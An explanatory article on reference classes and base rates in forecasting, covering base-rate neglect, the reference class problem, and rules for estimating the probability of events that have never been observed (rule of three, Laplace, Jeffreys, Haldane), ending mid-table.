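# Reference classes and base rates for rare and unobserved events: when a statistical argument has predictive power

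## What are a reference class, a base rate and a statistical argument?

A reference class is the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new case to estimate its probability. A base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred, or how often it occurred per unit of time. An insurer uses both when pricing a policy from the claims of similar customers, as does a doctor who considers how common a disease is before ordering a test for it. When there are thousands of similar cases, the forecaster mostly has to count them. If the outcome has occurred only a handful of times, or never, the forecaster has to decide which cases count as similar and how much weight to give an absence of events as evidence, so forecasters who agree on every fact in the record can still reach very different probabilities.

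### The form of the argument

A statistical argument infers the probability of an outcome in one member of a class from the frequency of that outcome in the class. It has two premises and a conclusion:

- A proportion r of the members of class F have outcome G.
- This case is a member of F.
- Therefore the probability that this case has G is r.

Logicians call this a statistical syllogism, and many philosophers of probability call it direct inference. Thorn gives an example in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*: 5% of dogs have fleas and Flint is the neighbour's dog, so the probability that Flint has fleas is 0.05. Dogs are the reference class, 5% is the base rate, having fleas is the outcome and Flint is the new case.

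The conclusion is weaker than that of a deductive argument in two ways. First, Flint either has fleas or does not, so 0.05 describes what someone who knows only that Flint is a dog should expect. Thorn therefore treats such probabilities as relative to the situation of the person drawing the inference. Second, the conclusion is provisional. Flint is also a dachshund, and a forecaster who learns how often dachshunds have fleas may have good reason to drop the 0.05 figure.

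### Why base rates matter

Suppose a condition affects 1 person in 1,000. A test detects every case but also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. A person picked at random tests positive. How likely is this person to have the condition?

Among 100,000 people, 100 have the condition and all of them test positive. Of the 99,900 who do not have it, 5%, or 4,995, also test positive. So of the 5,095 people who test positive, 100 have the condition, which is just under 2%. A positive result raises the probability of having the condition about twentyfold, but the probability is still low because there are so many healthy people that the 5% who test positive outnumber everyone with the condition.

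The same calculation introduces two terms. The prior is the probability that a forecaster gives to a hypothesis before counting the evidence in question. Here it is 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on another. A positive result is certain for someone with the condition and has a probability of 5% for someone without it, so the ratio is 1 divided by 0.05, or 20. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then takes a simple form:

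posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after the evidence. They come to 20 to 999, which is again just under 2%.

In this example the base rate supplies the prior. *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, a guide from the forecasting website Metaculus, lists "prior probability" among several terms that people use interchangeably with "base rate", but the two can differ. A base rate is a kind of data, whereas a prior is the probability a person holds at a given stage of an inquiry, whatever its source. If the same person takes a second test of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first test's, the prior for that test is 2%, although the base rate in the population is still 0.1%. A second positive result raises the probability to about 29%.

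### Base-rate neglect

Many people get the test question wrong. When Casscells and colleagues put a version of it to physicians in a study published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, only 18% gave the correct answer, 2%, and 45% answered 95%, according to Johnson and Tubau's *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (2015). Subtracting the false positive rate from 100% gives 95%, but this ignores how rare the disease is. When other researchers repeated the question in 2014 with 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students, 14 got it right, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*.

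The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had by then made this error famous as base-rate neglect. In the best-known experiment of *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), they told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed and tested 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and that there was a short personality sketch of each. They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five sketches and gave the probability that each described an engineer. A given sketch has the same likelihood ratio for both groups, so the second group's odds that it describes an engineer should be 49/9, or about 5.4, times the first group's. If the first group says 50%, the second should say about 84%. The averages were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second.

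One sketch described a man called Dick in terms that had no bearing on either profession. The right answers were therefore 30% in one group and 70% in the other, but the median answer in both was 50%. When Kahneman and Tversky asked about a man drawn at random, with no sketch, people correctly answered 30% and 70%. They knew how to use the base rate, but stopped using it when given an uninformative description.

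The lower the base rate, the stronger a description has to be to outweigh it. In a problem that *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* takes from earlier research, Jo comes from a group of 995 nurses and 5 doctors, lives in a luxury villa and cares a great deal about career development. Most people guess that Jo is a doctor. The prior odds that Jo is a doctor are 1 to 199, so the description would have to fit doctors 199 times as often as nurses just to make the two equally likely.

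These results make the extent of base-rate neglect seem clearer than it is. When Cosmides and Tooby restated the test problem in numbers of people, 72% of their participants solved it. But their wording also stated that the test catches every case, which the physicians' version did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using numbers of people. Johnson and Tubau add that the typical mistakes change with the format of the question, and that some people make the opposite error and report the base rate alone. Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, tried a wider range of problems and modelled each participant separately. They found neglect across the range, but one cluster of participants ignored the base rate almost entirely while another took it into account almost entirely, so an average over all of them describes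 hardly anyone.

People can also reason correctly from a base rate that is wrong. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* surveyed 414 doctors, whose median estimate of the chance, before any test, that a patient had breast cancer was 10%, while the evidence pointed to 0.2%. With a test like the one above, correct use of Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 4% after a positive result if the prior is 0.2%, and 69% if the prior is 10%.

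### Exchangeability, mechanism and hazard rate

Cases are exchangeable for a forecaster who has no reason to tell them apart, so that their order and labels carry no information about the outcome. In the engineers experiment, nothing distinguishes a man drawn at random from the other 99, so if 30 of the hundred are engineers, the probability that he is one is 30%. Once the forecaster reads that the man spends his free time on carpentry and mathematical puzzles, the man is no longer exchangeable with the rest, and the base rate is only a starting point for the estimate.

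A mechanism is the causal process that produces or prevents an outcome. Dogs catch fleas from other infested animals or from places those animals have been, and some drugs kill fleas. Knowing the mechanism helps a forecaster judge which differences between cases matter. A dose of flea medicine last week affects Flint's chance of having fleas, but the dog's name does not.

Some base rates are frequencies over time, and for these the hazard rate is often useful. It is the probability per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a chapter of course notes on forecasting, uses the example of how likely Joe Biden was, as of November 2021, to be president of the United States on 1 November 2024. Biden was 78, and actuarial tables gave a death rate of about 5.1% a year at that age. He would have to survive each of the three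 years in turn, so at a constant rate his chance of surviving all three was 0.949 × 0.949 × 0.949, or about 85%.

The words "given that it has not happened yet" make a difference. Presidents had completed 49 of 58 terms, or 84%. But Biden had already served 288 days, and five of the presidents who failed to finish a term had left office sooner than that. Without those five the record is 49 of 53, or 92%. (Biden was still in office on the date in question, an outcome that does little to tell a good forecast of 84% from a good forecast of 92%.)

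### Inside view and outside view

The outside view is a forecast based on the outcomes of similar cases, setting aside the details of the present one. The inside view is a forecast based on the details and causes of the present case. The distinction goes back to *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, which calls them the "external" and "internal" approaches. Its example is a building project. A planner who takes the internal approach considers late deliveries, strikes and bad weather, finds each of them unlikely, and expects to finish on time. But a project can go wrong in many ways. With ten independent sources of delay, each with a probability of 5%, the chance that at least one occurs is about 40%. A planner who takes the external approach asks how long such projects usually take, and does not need to list the possible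 problems.

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes making the same mistake. In the 1970s he led a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. After about a year, the members privately wrote down how much longer they needed, and their answers clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how comparable teams had fared. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years, yet a few minutes earlier his own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The work took another eight years. Kahneman calls such a close match a fluke. He favors the outside view because, with a properly chosen reference class, it gives a rough idea of the range in which the answer lies.

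A forecaster can usually use both views. Kahneman recommends starting from the reference class and then adjusting for what is known about the case. For example, someone guessing a New York woman's height would start with the average for women in the city and raise the guess on learning that her son plays centre for his school's basketball team.

### Frequent, rare and unobserved events

A base rate is more useful when it is based on more events. The record of American presidents ranges from common events to rare ones. Completed terms are common, and one more or one fewer among the 58 would change the rate by less than two percentage points.

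Four US presidents have been assassinated, which gives a rate of about 7% per term. Only one of them was killed more than 288 days into a term, and counting that case alone gives 1.7%. Both figures are defensible, but they differ by a factor of four, and *Base Rates and Reference Classes* settles on 3.5% by judgement. Only one president, Richard Nixon, has resigned, so a second case would double the resignation rate.

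No president has lost office because a coup or an invasion abolished the presidency. This is a zero-event record, a run of trials or years in which the outcome could have occurred and did not. A statistical argument from this record gives a probability of exactly zero, which hardly anyone would accept. Under Bayes' rule, prior odds of zero stay at zero whatever likelihood ratio multiplies them, so a forecaster who took the figure literally would have to keep it even while a coup was under way. The chapter's author used judgement to put the probability below 1%, because the count could not supply that figure.

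Some problems have no run of trials at all. Kahneman and Tversky called such problems "essentially unique", and gave as examples the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. They thought an expert facing such a problem had to rely on the particulars of the case alone.

### Correct arguments and predictive arguments

Whether a statistical argument is correct and whether it has predictive power are separate questions. It is correct if the frequency in its first premise is true and the case belongs to the class. It has predictive power to the degree that it improves forecasts of new cases over those the forecaster would have made without it.

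Suppose the neighbour gave Flint an effective flea medicine last week. It is still true that 5% of dogs have fleas and that Flint is a dog, so the argument is as correct as before. But for anyone who knows about the medicine, 5% is a worse forecast than the one they would have made without the statistic.

The predictive power of a statistical argument therefore depends partly on what the forecaster already knows. Suppose 50 of 1,000 dogs have fleas, and each forecast is scored by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting fleas as 1 and no fleas as 0. Someone who knows nothing and says 50% for every dog has an average error of 0.25. Using the base rate and saying 5% for every dog reduces that error to 0.0475. A vet who has combed all the dogs already knows which ones have fleas, so the base rate doesn't improve her forecasts.

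An argument can also be useful without being exactly right. Fox's 40% came from memory, and a proper survey might have found 30% or 50%. Any of these figures would have been a better guide than a plan in which nobody had considered failure.

The two questions differ because forecasters observe one set of cases and make predictions about another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* describes an inference from the proportion of *observed* Fs that have been G to a conclusion about an F that nobody has observed yet. The step from observed to unobserved cases is small for dogs drawn at random from one population, because the examined and unexamined dogs are exchangeable. It can be very large for future events. For example, no invasion has ended the American presidency since 1789, but that would be just as true on the morning before an invasion as on any quiet morning.

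## How does the choice of reference class change the probability?

Every case belongs to many classes. Flint is a dog, a dachshund, a pet and an animal that lives next door to the forecaster, and the share of members with fleas may differ between these classes. A statistical syllogism can use any of them, so a forecaster can reach different probabilities for the same event from true premises. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

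The English logician John Venn described this problem in 1866. Suppose John Smith is 30, lives in India and has cancer, and someone wants to know the chance that he will live another year. In Venn's made-up figures, 98 in 100 men of that age survive the year, but only 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer do. The figures don't show which group to use, and Venn concluded that the choice has to rest on other knowledge, such as what cancer does to people.

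Two true proportions can support opposite expectations about the same man. Deductive arguments do not have this problem. If no man with Smith's kind of cancer lives five years, then Smith will not, and no true statement about another group he belongs to, such as residents of India, can contradict that.

### The narrowest class with adequate statistics

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest reference class for which there are adequate statistics, and most later writers start from this rule. *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 2013), which dates from the 1980s, illustrates it with baseball. A forecaster wants the probability that the New York Mets will win their next game, a home game in which Dwight Gooden will pitch and Keith Hernandez will bat. There are figures for home games and for home games with Gooden pitching, but none that involve Hernandez. Under Reichenbach's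 rule, the forecaster uses home games with Gooden pitching. The forecaster can't use the narrowest class of all, which contains only the next game, because there are no statistics for it.

Kyburg (2013), in *Objective Probability*, also from the 1980s, turns the rule into a procedure. The forecaster lists every class that includes the case and has a known rate, then keeps a class only if it lies inside every other listed class with a different rate. The remaining classes all have the same rate, which is the probability. If 5% of dogs and 3% of dachshunds have fleas, "dachshunds" stays on the list, because all dachshunds are dogs, and "dogs" comes off. With Venn's figures for John Smith, neither class lies inside the other, since some residents of India do not have cancer and some people with cancer do not live in India, so both come off and the list is empty.

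Exact rates are rarely known, so Kyburg uses intervals instead. Two intervals conflict only if neither contains the other. Suppose the Mets win between 30% and 50% of their home games, and the forecaster knows nothing about home games in which both Gooden and Hernandez play. The interval for those games is 0% to 100%. It contains the interval for all home games, so the two don't conflict, and the forecaster uses 30% to 50%. This is why a narrow class with no data does not displace a broader one with good data.

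When the intervals conflict, the forecaster uses the narrower class if it lies inside the broader one. If neither class lies inside the other, the forecaster can't use either. In Loui's example, the win rate is 40% to 80% in home games and 30% to 70% in games with Hernandez. The forecaster then has to find another class, which usually supports only a vaguer conclusion.

Kyburg thought that this approach also covered events that happen only once. Each toss of a coin is unique in its exact speed and height, but people treat tosses as repeatable because they have learned which differences matter. Similarly, someone who has known Sam for years has a rough idea of how often Sam stays at home on a weeknight, although tonight has never happened before. Under the interval rule every event has some probability, but the interval can be as wide as 0 to 1, which gives a forecaster no information.

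### Two overlapping classes

Venn also gave an example in which two reference classes lead to opposite predictions for the same man. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen and helps nine in ten people with consumption, the old name for tuberculosis. John Smith is an Englishman with consumption, so his probability of being harmed there is nine in ten if he is classed as an Englishman, but at most one in ten if he is classed as a consumptive.

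Both statistics can be true, and together they barely constrain the rate among consumptive Englishmen. Madeira might cure or kill nearly all of them. Venn thought that the state of a man's lungs probably matters more than where he was born, but he pointed out that this is medical knowledge, which the two tables do not contain. Reichenbach advised collecting data on the overlap between the two classes.

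Without such data, an insurer could still price Smith's policy from either table. Its prices would be right on average over many customers, because each table is correct on average for its own class. But Venn noted that if consumptive Englishmen compared the two prices, they would all apply under whichever class was cheaper, changing the mix of customers on which the tables depended.

Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, argues that a forecaster can often draw a conclusion without data on the overlap. Robert lives on the south side of a building, where 60% of residents own a car, and on the third floor, where 40% do. Form every possible pair of one south-side resident and one third-floor resident, and keep the pairs in which both own a car or neither does. Robert paired with himself is one of these pairs. Both own a car in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of all pairs, and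 neither does in 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%, so half of the pairs that remain are car owners, and Thorn concludes that the probability for Robert is 50%. In general, for rates r₁ and r₂:

r = r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂))

Loui had derived the same formula from Kyburg's system and noted that using it is like assuming that the two classes provide independent evidence.

The formula gives poor results for rare events. Suppose a disease affects 1% of the whole population and also 1% of each of two overlapping classes. Belonging to either class then doesn't change the probability of disease, so the estimate for someone in both should stay at 1%. The formula gives about 0.01% because it is equivalent to Bayes' rule with a prior of 50%, which may be reasonable for car ownership but is far too high for a rare disease. A forecaster who knows the rate in the whole population can do better by multiplying the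 odds in the two classes and dividing by the odds in the population, which gives 1% here. This still assumes that the two traits are independent, both among people with the disease and among people without it.

Sometimes the counts determine the answer even when the rates for different reference classes conflict. In a puzzle that philosophers use to illustrate the problem, 1,000 people attend a rodeo, but only 10 of them paid. The attendees include 10 former Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. The probability that he paid seems to be 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on whether the reference class is all attendees, former Boy Scouts or Canadians. But 9 former Scouts and 2 Canadians make 11, and only 10 people paid, so at least one person who paid belongs to both groups. Alfred is the only person in both, so he must have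 paid.

### Hájek's argument that every theory of probability has the problem

Reichenbach was a frequentist, who defined probability as the frequency of an outcome in a class. On that view, a single event has no probability until someone puts it in a class. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the other main interpretations of probability also face versions of the reference class problem, which many philosophers have thought affects only frequentists.

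Under the classical interpretation, one divides the possibilities into equally likely cases and counts them, so the probability depends on how one divides them. For example, suppose we know only that a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre. The probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a metre is 1/2 if all lengths are equally likely, 1/4 if all face areas are, and 1/8 if all volumes are. Under the logical interpretation, probability is the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, which varies with the evidence one includes and the language one uses to describe it. Under the propensity interpretation, probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, and one has to decide which features belong to the set-up.

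Subjectivists take probability to be a person's degree of belief. Those who require only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another avoid the reference class problem, but they have no reason to prefer one consistent set of beliefs to another. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they don't make clear why anyone should use probability as a guide to action. Subjectivists who also require beliefs to match known frequencies have to specify which frequencies, so they still face the reference class problem.

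Hájek separates two questions. The metaphysical question is what makes one number, and no other, the probability that John Smith survives the year. The epistemological question is which number to use when, for example, pricing Smith's life insurance. He thinks the metaphysical question rests on a mistake, because no event has a probability on its own. Textbooks usually start from unconditional probabilities and define the probability of A given B as a ratio:

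P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Hájek proposes to treat the conditional probability P(A | B) as basic instead. The figures of 98%, 90% and 20% are then three different quantities rather than conflicting values for Smith's probability of survival, just as a car can move at 50 miles an hour relative to the road and 10 relative to the truck in front. Hájek concedes that the epistemological question remains, and an insurer still has to choose one of the three figures.

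Specifying the reference class may not be enough to determine the probability. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) argues that two mortality tables for consumptive Englishmen aged 50 can contain different rates. Someone who asks for the probability given that class still has to choose a table.

### Broad classes and small classes

Forecasters face the epistemological question, and in practice they must trade relevance against the amount of data. Venn noted that one could place John Smith in the class of all animals, most of which die within a year, but this would tell us very little about a man of 30. A class of people who match Smith in every respect would contain only Smith. Venn advised dropping Smith's characteristics one at a time, which makes the class larger and less similar to him, until the extra cases are no longer worth the loss of similarity.

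The choice of reference class can change the probability a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 recorded bridges had to close within ten years because of structural faults. A town is about to build a bridge on clay. Of the 10,000 bridges, 100 stand on clay, and 3 of those closed. Only 4 of the bridges on clay have the same design as the new one, and none of them closed.

| Class | Bridges | Closures | Raw rate | 95% interval | Estimate after partial pooling |
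|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bridges | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.8% to 1.2% | |
| On clay | 100 | 3 | 3% | 0.6% to 8.5% | 1.7% |
| On clay, same design | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 60% | 1.0% |

The interval is the range of underlying rates that fit the count reasonably well. The raw rate for bridges on clay is three times the general rate, but with only three closures the difference could easily be due to chance. The four bridges of the same design provide almost no information, because even if a tenth of such bridges had to close, there would be a 66% chance of no closures among four.

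Reichenbach's rule requires the forecaster to decide which of these records is adequate. Kyburg's interval rule appears to avoid that decision, but its result depends on the confidence level. Both of the wider intervals contain the interval for all bridges, so they don't conflict with it, and the forecaster uses 0.8% to 1.2% even for a bridge on clay. With 80% intervals, the range is about 0.9% to 1.1% for all bridges and 1.1% to 6.6% for bridges on clay. These ranges conflict, so the forecaster uses the more specific class, and the estimate for a bridge on clay rises to 1.1% to 6.6%.

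Statisticians usually prefer partial pooling, which moves the estimated rate for a small class toward the rate of a larger one, and moves it further when the small class has less data. One way is to add imaginary cases at the general rate. A prior worth 200 cases at 1% adds 200 bridges and 2 closures to each class. The estimate for bridges on clay becomes (3 + 2) / (100 + 200), or about 1.7%, and the estimate for the four bridges of the same design becomes (0 + 2) / (4 + 200), or about 1.0%. The class's own data get a third of the weight in the estimate for bridges on clay, but only about 2% in the estimate for the four bridges.

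Using 200 assumes that the true rates of classes like this one vary around 1% with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. A forecaster with records for many other soil types can replace 200 with an estimate based on how much their rates vary. Otherwise the number is a judgement, and it affects the result. A prior worth 20 cases gives 2.7% for bridges on clay, and one worth 2,000 cases gives 1.1%.

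The forecaster also has to choose which larger class to pool toward. All four bridges of the same design stand on clay, so it would be just as natural to pool them toward the 1.7% estimate for clay as toward the 1% for all bridges. That gives 1.6% instead of 1.0%. Pooling makes the choice of class less drastic, since no class has to win outright, but the forecaster still has to make it. (Forecasters who cannot decide between classes often average over several of them.)

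### Model selection

In 2009 the law professor Edward Cheng proposed that courts choose among reference classes the way statisticians choose among competing models. The debate was prompted partly by the case of Charles Shonubi, whom US customs officers caught smuggling heroin through Kennedy airport in New York. His sentence depended on how much heroin he had carried on seven earlier trips, which nobody had weighed. The court estimated the amount from what officers had found on other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport. It could have included smugglers of other nationalities or at other airports, which might have changed the estimate.

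Dividing a record into smaller classes always makes a model fit the past at least as well, if only because the model fits some of the noise. Model selection criteria therefore subtract a penalty for each additional rate the model estimates. In the bridge example, giving clay its own rate improves the fit by 2.7, measured as twice the gain in the logarithm of the likelihood. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) sets the penalty at 2, so the split is just worth making. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) sets it at the logarithm of the number of cases, here 9.2, so the split is not worthwhile. Giving the four bridges of the same design their own rate as well improves the fit by only 0.25, less than either penalty.

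The criteria can disagree, so someone has to choose between them. Cheng's proposal suits a courtroom better than forecasting in general, because a judge only has to decide which side's proposed class is better, not find the best class of all.

Both criteria offer little help with an event that has never happened. If no bridge had ever closed, a rate of zero would fit every class perfectly, so no split could improve the fit. Both criteria would then always favour the broadest class, regardless of what engineers knew about the effect of clay. Choosing a rate for a class with no recorded events is a separate problem.

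### Many predictions at once

In 2025 the computer scientist Aaron Roth and the philosopher Alexander Tolbert argued that the problem becomes smaller when someone has to make many predictions. Suppose a hospital has two models that predict whether patients will need to return within 12 weeks. For every group the hospital has checked, such as men or diabetics, each model's average prediction is close to the share of patients who returned. But the two models give very different probabilities for many individual patients.

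Roth and Tolbert form a new reference class from all the patients for whom A's prediction is much higher than B's. Say that A's predictions average 30% in this group and B's average 10%. The share who returned cannot be close to both figures. If it was 28%, B was badly wrong about this group, and if it was 20%, both models were. The hospital then shifts the faulty model's predictions toward the observed rate, which reduces that model's average squared error, and compares the two models again. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so this process has to end, and when it does the two models nearly agree about nearly all patients.

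Roth and Tolbert estimate that if two models are fairly accurate to begin with, about 800 rounds and 34,000 records are enough to bring their predictions within 5 percentage points of each other for 95% of patients.

That 5-point tolerance is too loose for rare events, since it would count predictions of 0.1% and 4% as agreeing. By the same formula, getting two models of a 1% event to within half a percentage point of each other in all but 0.5% of cases would take about 34 million records. The procedure also cannot guarantee agreement about any one patient, who may be among the few for whom A and B still differ. If an event will happen only once, there is no group of similar disagreements to check against outcomes. Roth and Tolbert accept that the reference class problem remains unsolved for single cases.

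### Probabilities as model predictions

Höltgen denies that the choice of reference class is a problem to solve, and treats every probability as the output of a prediction method. A method consists of a simplified description of the situation and a rule that turns the description into a number. For example, Angelina Jolie's doctors estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. They presumably described her as a woman with a certain genetic mutation and looked up the rate for such women. Höltgen thinks Jolie was right to call this her own risk, as long as we remember that another method could have given a different number and that there is no true number.

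According to Höltgen, calibration makes a method useful. A set of predictions is calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that happen, so that about 30 of 100 events with a predicted probability of 30% occur. Someone for whom getting wet is three times as bad as carrying an umbrella on a dry day should take an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated both for days above that threshold and for days below it, the total harm from following this policy will match what the forecasts implied.

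Different methods can be calibrated on different sets of events, and Höltgen advises choosing a method that is likely to be calibrated on the set you care about. This fits Venn's insurer, who could use the table for Englishmen or the table for consumptives because each was calibrated on its own class. But a calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Someone who predicts the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated, but their forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

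A good record is some evidence that a method will stay calibrated. Höltgen shows that if a method's predictions are too high by an average of 20 percentage points over a large population of events, fewer than 0.4% of possible samples of 500 events would have an average error below 5 points. The argument holds only if future events come from the same population as the past ones.

Höltgen admits that single high-stakes decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer, are harder. We can't expect a handful of predictions to be calibrated, so Höltgen judges the policy behind a decision instead of the decision itself, and suggests more caution than for a long run of small bets. A method's good record still gives some reason to trust its next prediction, though possibly a weak one. To apply that record to an event with no close precedent, a forecaster has to decide which earlier predictions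 were similar enough to count, which is again a choice of reference class.

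## What rate can be given to something that has never happened?

Suppose a warehouse has stored the same two chemicals side by side for 80 years without an explosion, and its owner wants to know the chance of one in the next ten years. The base rate is 0 in 80, which taken literally means an explosion will never happen. In 2011 Raymond Freeman described 13 ways to estimate the frequency of a catastrophe that has not happened yet, according to *What To Do When Nothing Has Happened*, a blog summary of his article. The best-known rules put the warehouse's chance of an explosion anywhere from about 0.13% to 11%.

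### The rule of three

A record with no events is evidence against high rates. Suppose a warehouse has the same chance p of an explosion every year, independently of other years. The chance of a year without an explosion is then 1 − p, and the chance of n such years is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 10%, only about 1 warehouse in 4,600 would get through 80 years without an explosion. If p were 1%, about 45% would, so an 80-year record without an explosion is compatible with that rate.

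The rule of three looks for the rate at which the record would have had a 5% chance. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) derives it like this:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 80 years, 3/n is 3.75%, and solving the first equation exactly gives 3.7%. At that rate, the chance of an explosion within ten years would be 31%.

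The 3.7% is an upper bound, not an estimate. Lower rates fit the record better, and a rate of zero fits it best. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors' attention in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death.

A very low upper bound on an event's rate requires a long record. The formula in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) requires 299 trials without the event to support the claim that its rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to support the claim that it is below 0.1%.

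The bound also applies to only one kind of event at a time. If an owner lists 20 kinds of accident that have never happened and gives each a 3.7% limit, the chance that at least one limit is wrong can exceed 5%. One simple correction divides the 5% among the 20 kinds, which raises each limit to 7.2%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops more refined methods for this situation. To estimate the chance that the next accident will be of *any* new kind, statisticians often use the Good-Turing estimate, which is the share of past accidents whose kind has occurred exactly once. If 12 of 80 recorded accidents were the only ones of their kind, that chance is about 15%.

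Treating the bound as an estimate can cause serious mistakes. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes the case of Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, who tested positive for a metabolic disorder that affects about 1 baby in 250,000. About 13,000 babies had taken the test before her, all with correct negative results, so there had never been a false positive. The rule of three puts the false positive rate at 3 in 13,000 at most. If we use that bound as the rate, Bayes' rule gives Casey less than a 2% chance of having the disorder, while a rate of zero would make it certain. The paper's best estimate of the rate was 1 in 14,000, which makes the chance about 5%. Using the upper bound makes a dangerous condition look less likely, even though a high false positive rate sounds cautious.

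For a single best estimate, Quigley, Revie and Dawson suggest 2/(5n) in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. This approximates the figure that minimises the largest expected error. It gives the warehouse a rate of 0.5% a year, or 4.9% over ten years. They also use the formula to compare medical procedures, which it can't do reliably. In one example, 1 in 100 sepsis deaths is preventable nationally, and a hospital that has changed its procedures sees no preventable deaths among 50 patients. The formula gives 0.8%, which they take as a sign of improvement. But a hospital that had changed nothing would have had a 61% chance of the same result.

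### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace took a different approach in 1774. Laplace's rule starts by assuming that every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which is called a uniform prior.

The rule can be derived without calculus by treating the yearly rate as a random number between 0 and 1. Each year gets its own random number from the same range, and an explosion happens in any year whose number is below the rate. After 80 years without an explosion, the rate must be the lowest of the 81 numbers so far. Next year's number is equally likely to land in any of 82 places in the ranking, and only one of those places is below the rate, so the chance of an explosion next year is 1 in 82, or 1.2%.

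Calculus gives the same answer for any number of clean trials, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

For the next ten years to pass without an explosion as well, the rate has to be the lowest of 91 numbers. Given that it is the lowest of the first 81, the chance that it is the lowest of all 91 is 81/91. The chance of at least one explosion is therefore 10/91, or 11%.

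When the event has occurred s times in n trials, the rule becomes (s + 1)/(n + 2). This amounts to adding two trials to the record, one with the event and one without. Forecasters call these a virtual success and a virtual failure, even when the event is harmful.

The British scientist Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that puts more weight on rates near 0 and near 1, because many things almost never happen or almost always do. This amounts to adding half a virtual success and half a virtual failure, so the estimate is (s + ½)/(n + 1). For the warehouse, the estimated chance of an explosion next year is 0.5/81, or 0.62%. The chance of ten more years without an explosion is 80.5/81 × 81.5/82 × … × 89.5/90, or 94.3%, so the chance of at least one explosion in that time is 5.7%.

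Both priors are supposed to represent having no information, yet one gives nearly twice the risk of the other. The difference would hardly matter with more events. If there had been 20 explosions at the warehouse in 80 years, Laplace's rule would give 25.6% for next year and Jeffreys's version 25.3%. Winkler and colleagues point out that both priors give a 50% chance that the rate is above one half. Few people would believe that about the side effects of a new drug, or about explosions in a warehouse.

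### Haldane's rule

Laplace's prior and Jeffreys's both rule out the possibility that the two chemicals cannot react at all, because each spreads its probability over a continuous range of rates and gives none to a rate of exactly zero. No clean record, however long, can therefore make it probable that the reaction will never happen, as *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) shows for the uniform prior. After 80 clean years, Laplace's rule gives only an even chance that the next 81 will be clean, and the chance shrinks toward zero over longer periods.

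In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane suggested giving "never" a probability of its own. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, set out the calculation and correct an error in Haldane's formula. Applied to the warehouse, it goes as follows:

- Before looking at the record, give a 50% chance that an explosion is impossible and a 50% chance that it is possible at an unknown rate, with a uniform prior over the rate.
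- If an explosion is impossible, 80 clean years are certain. If it is possible, their probability is 1/81. The likelihood ratio is therefore 81.
- The odds that an explosion is impossible rise from 1 to 1 to 81 to 1. The chance that it is possible falls to 1/82.
- If it is possible, Laplace's rule gives a 10/91 chance of an explosion in the next ten years. The overall chance is 1/82 × 10/91, or about 0.13%.

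| Rule | Next year | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Raw frequency | 0% | 0% |
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 3.7% | 31% |
| Laplace | 1.2% | 11% |
| Jeffreys | 0.62% | 5.7% |
| 2/(5n) | 0.50% | 4.9% |
| Haldane, even prior | 0.015% | 0.13% |

Laplace's and Haldane's rules use the same record and the same uniform prior over rates. They differ only in whether there might be no mechanism for an explosion, and this makes one answer 82 times the other. Even a small initial chance that an explosion is impossible has a large effect:

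| Initial chance that an explosion is impossible | Same chance after 80 clean years | Chance of an explosion in the next ten years |
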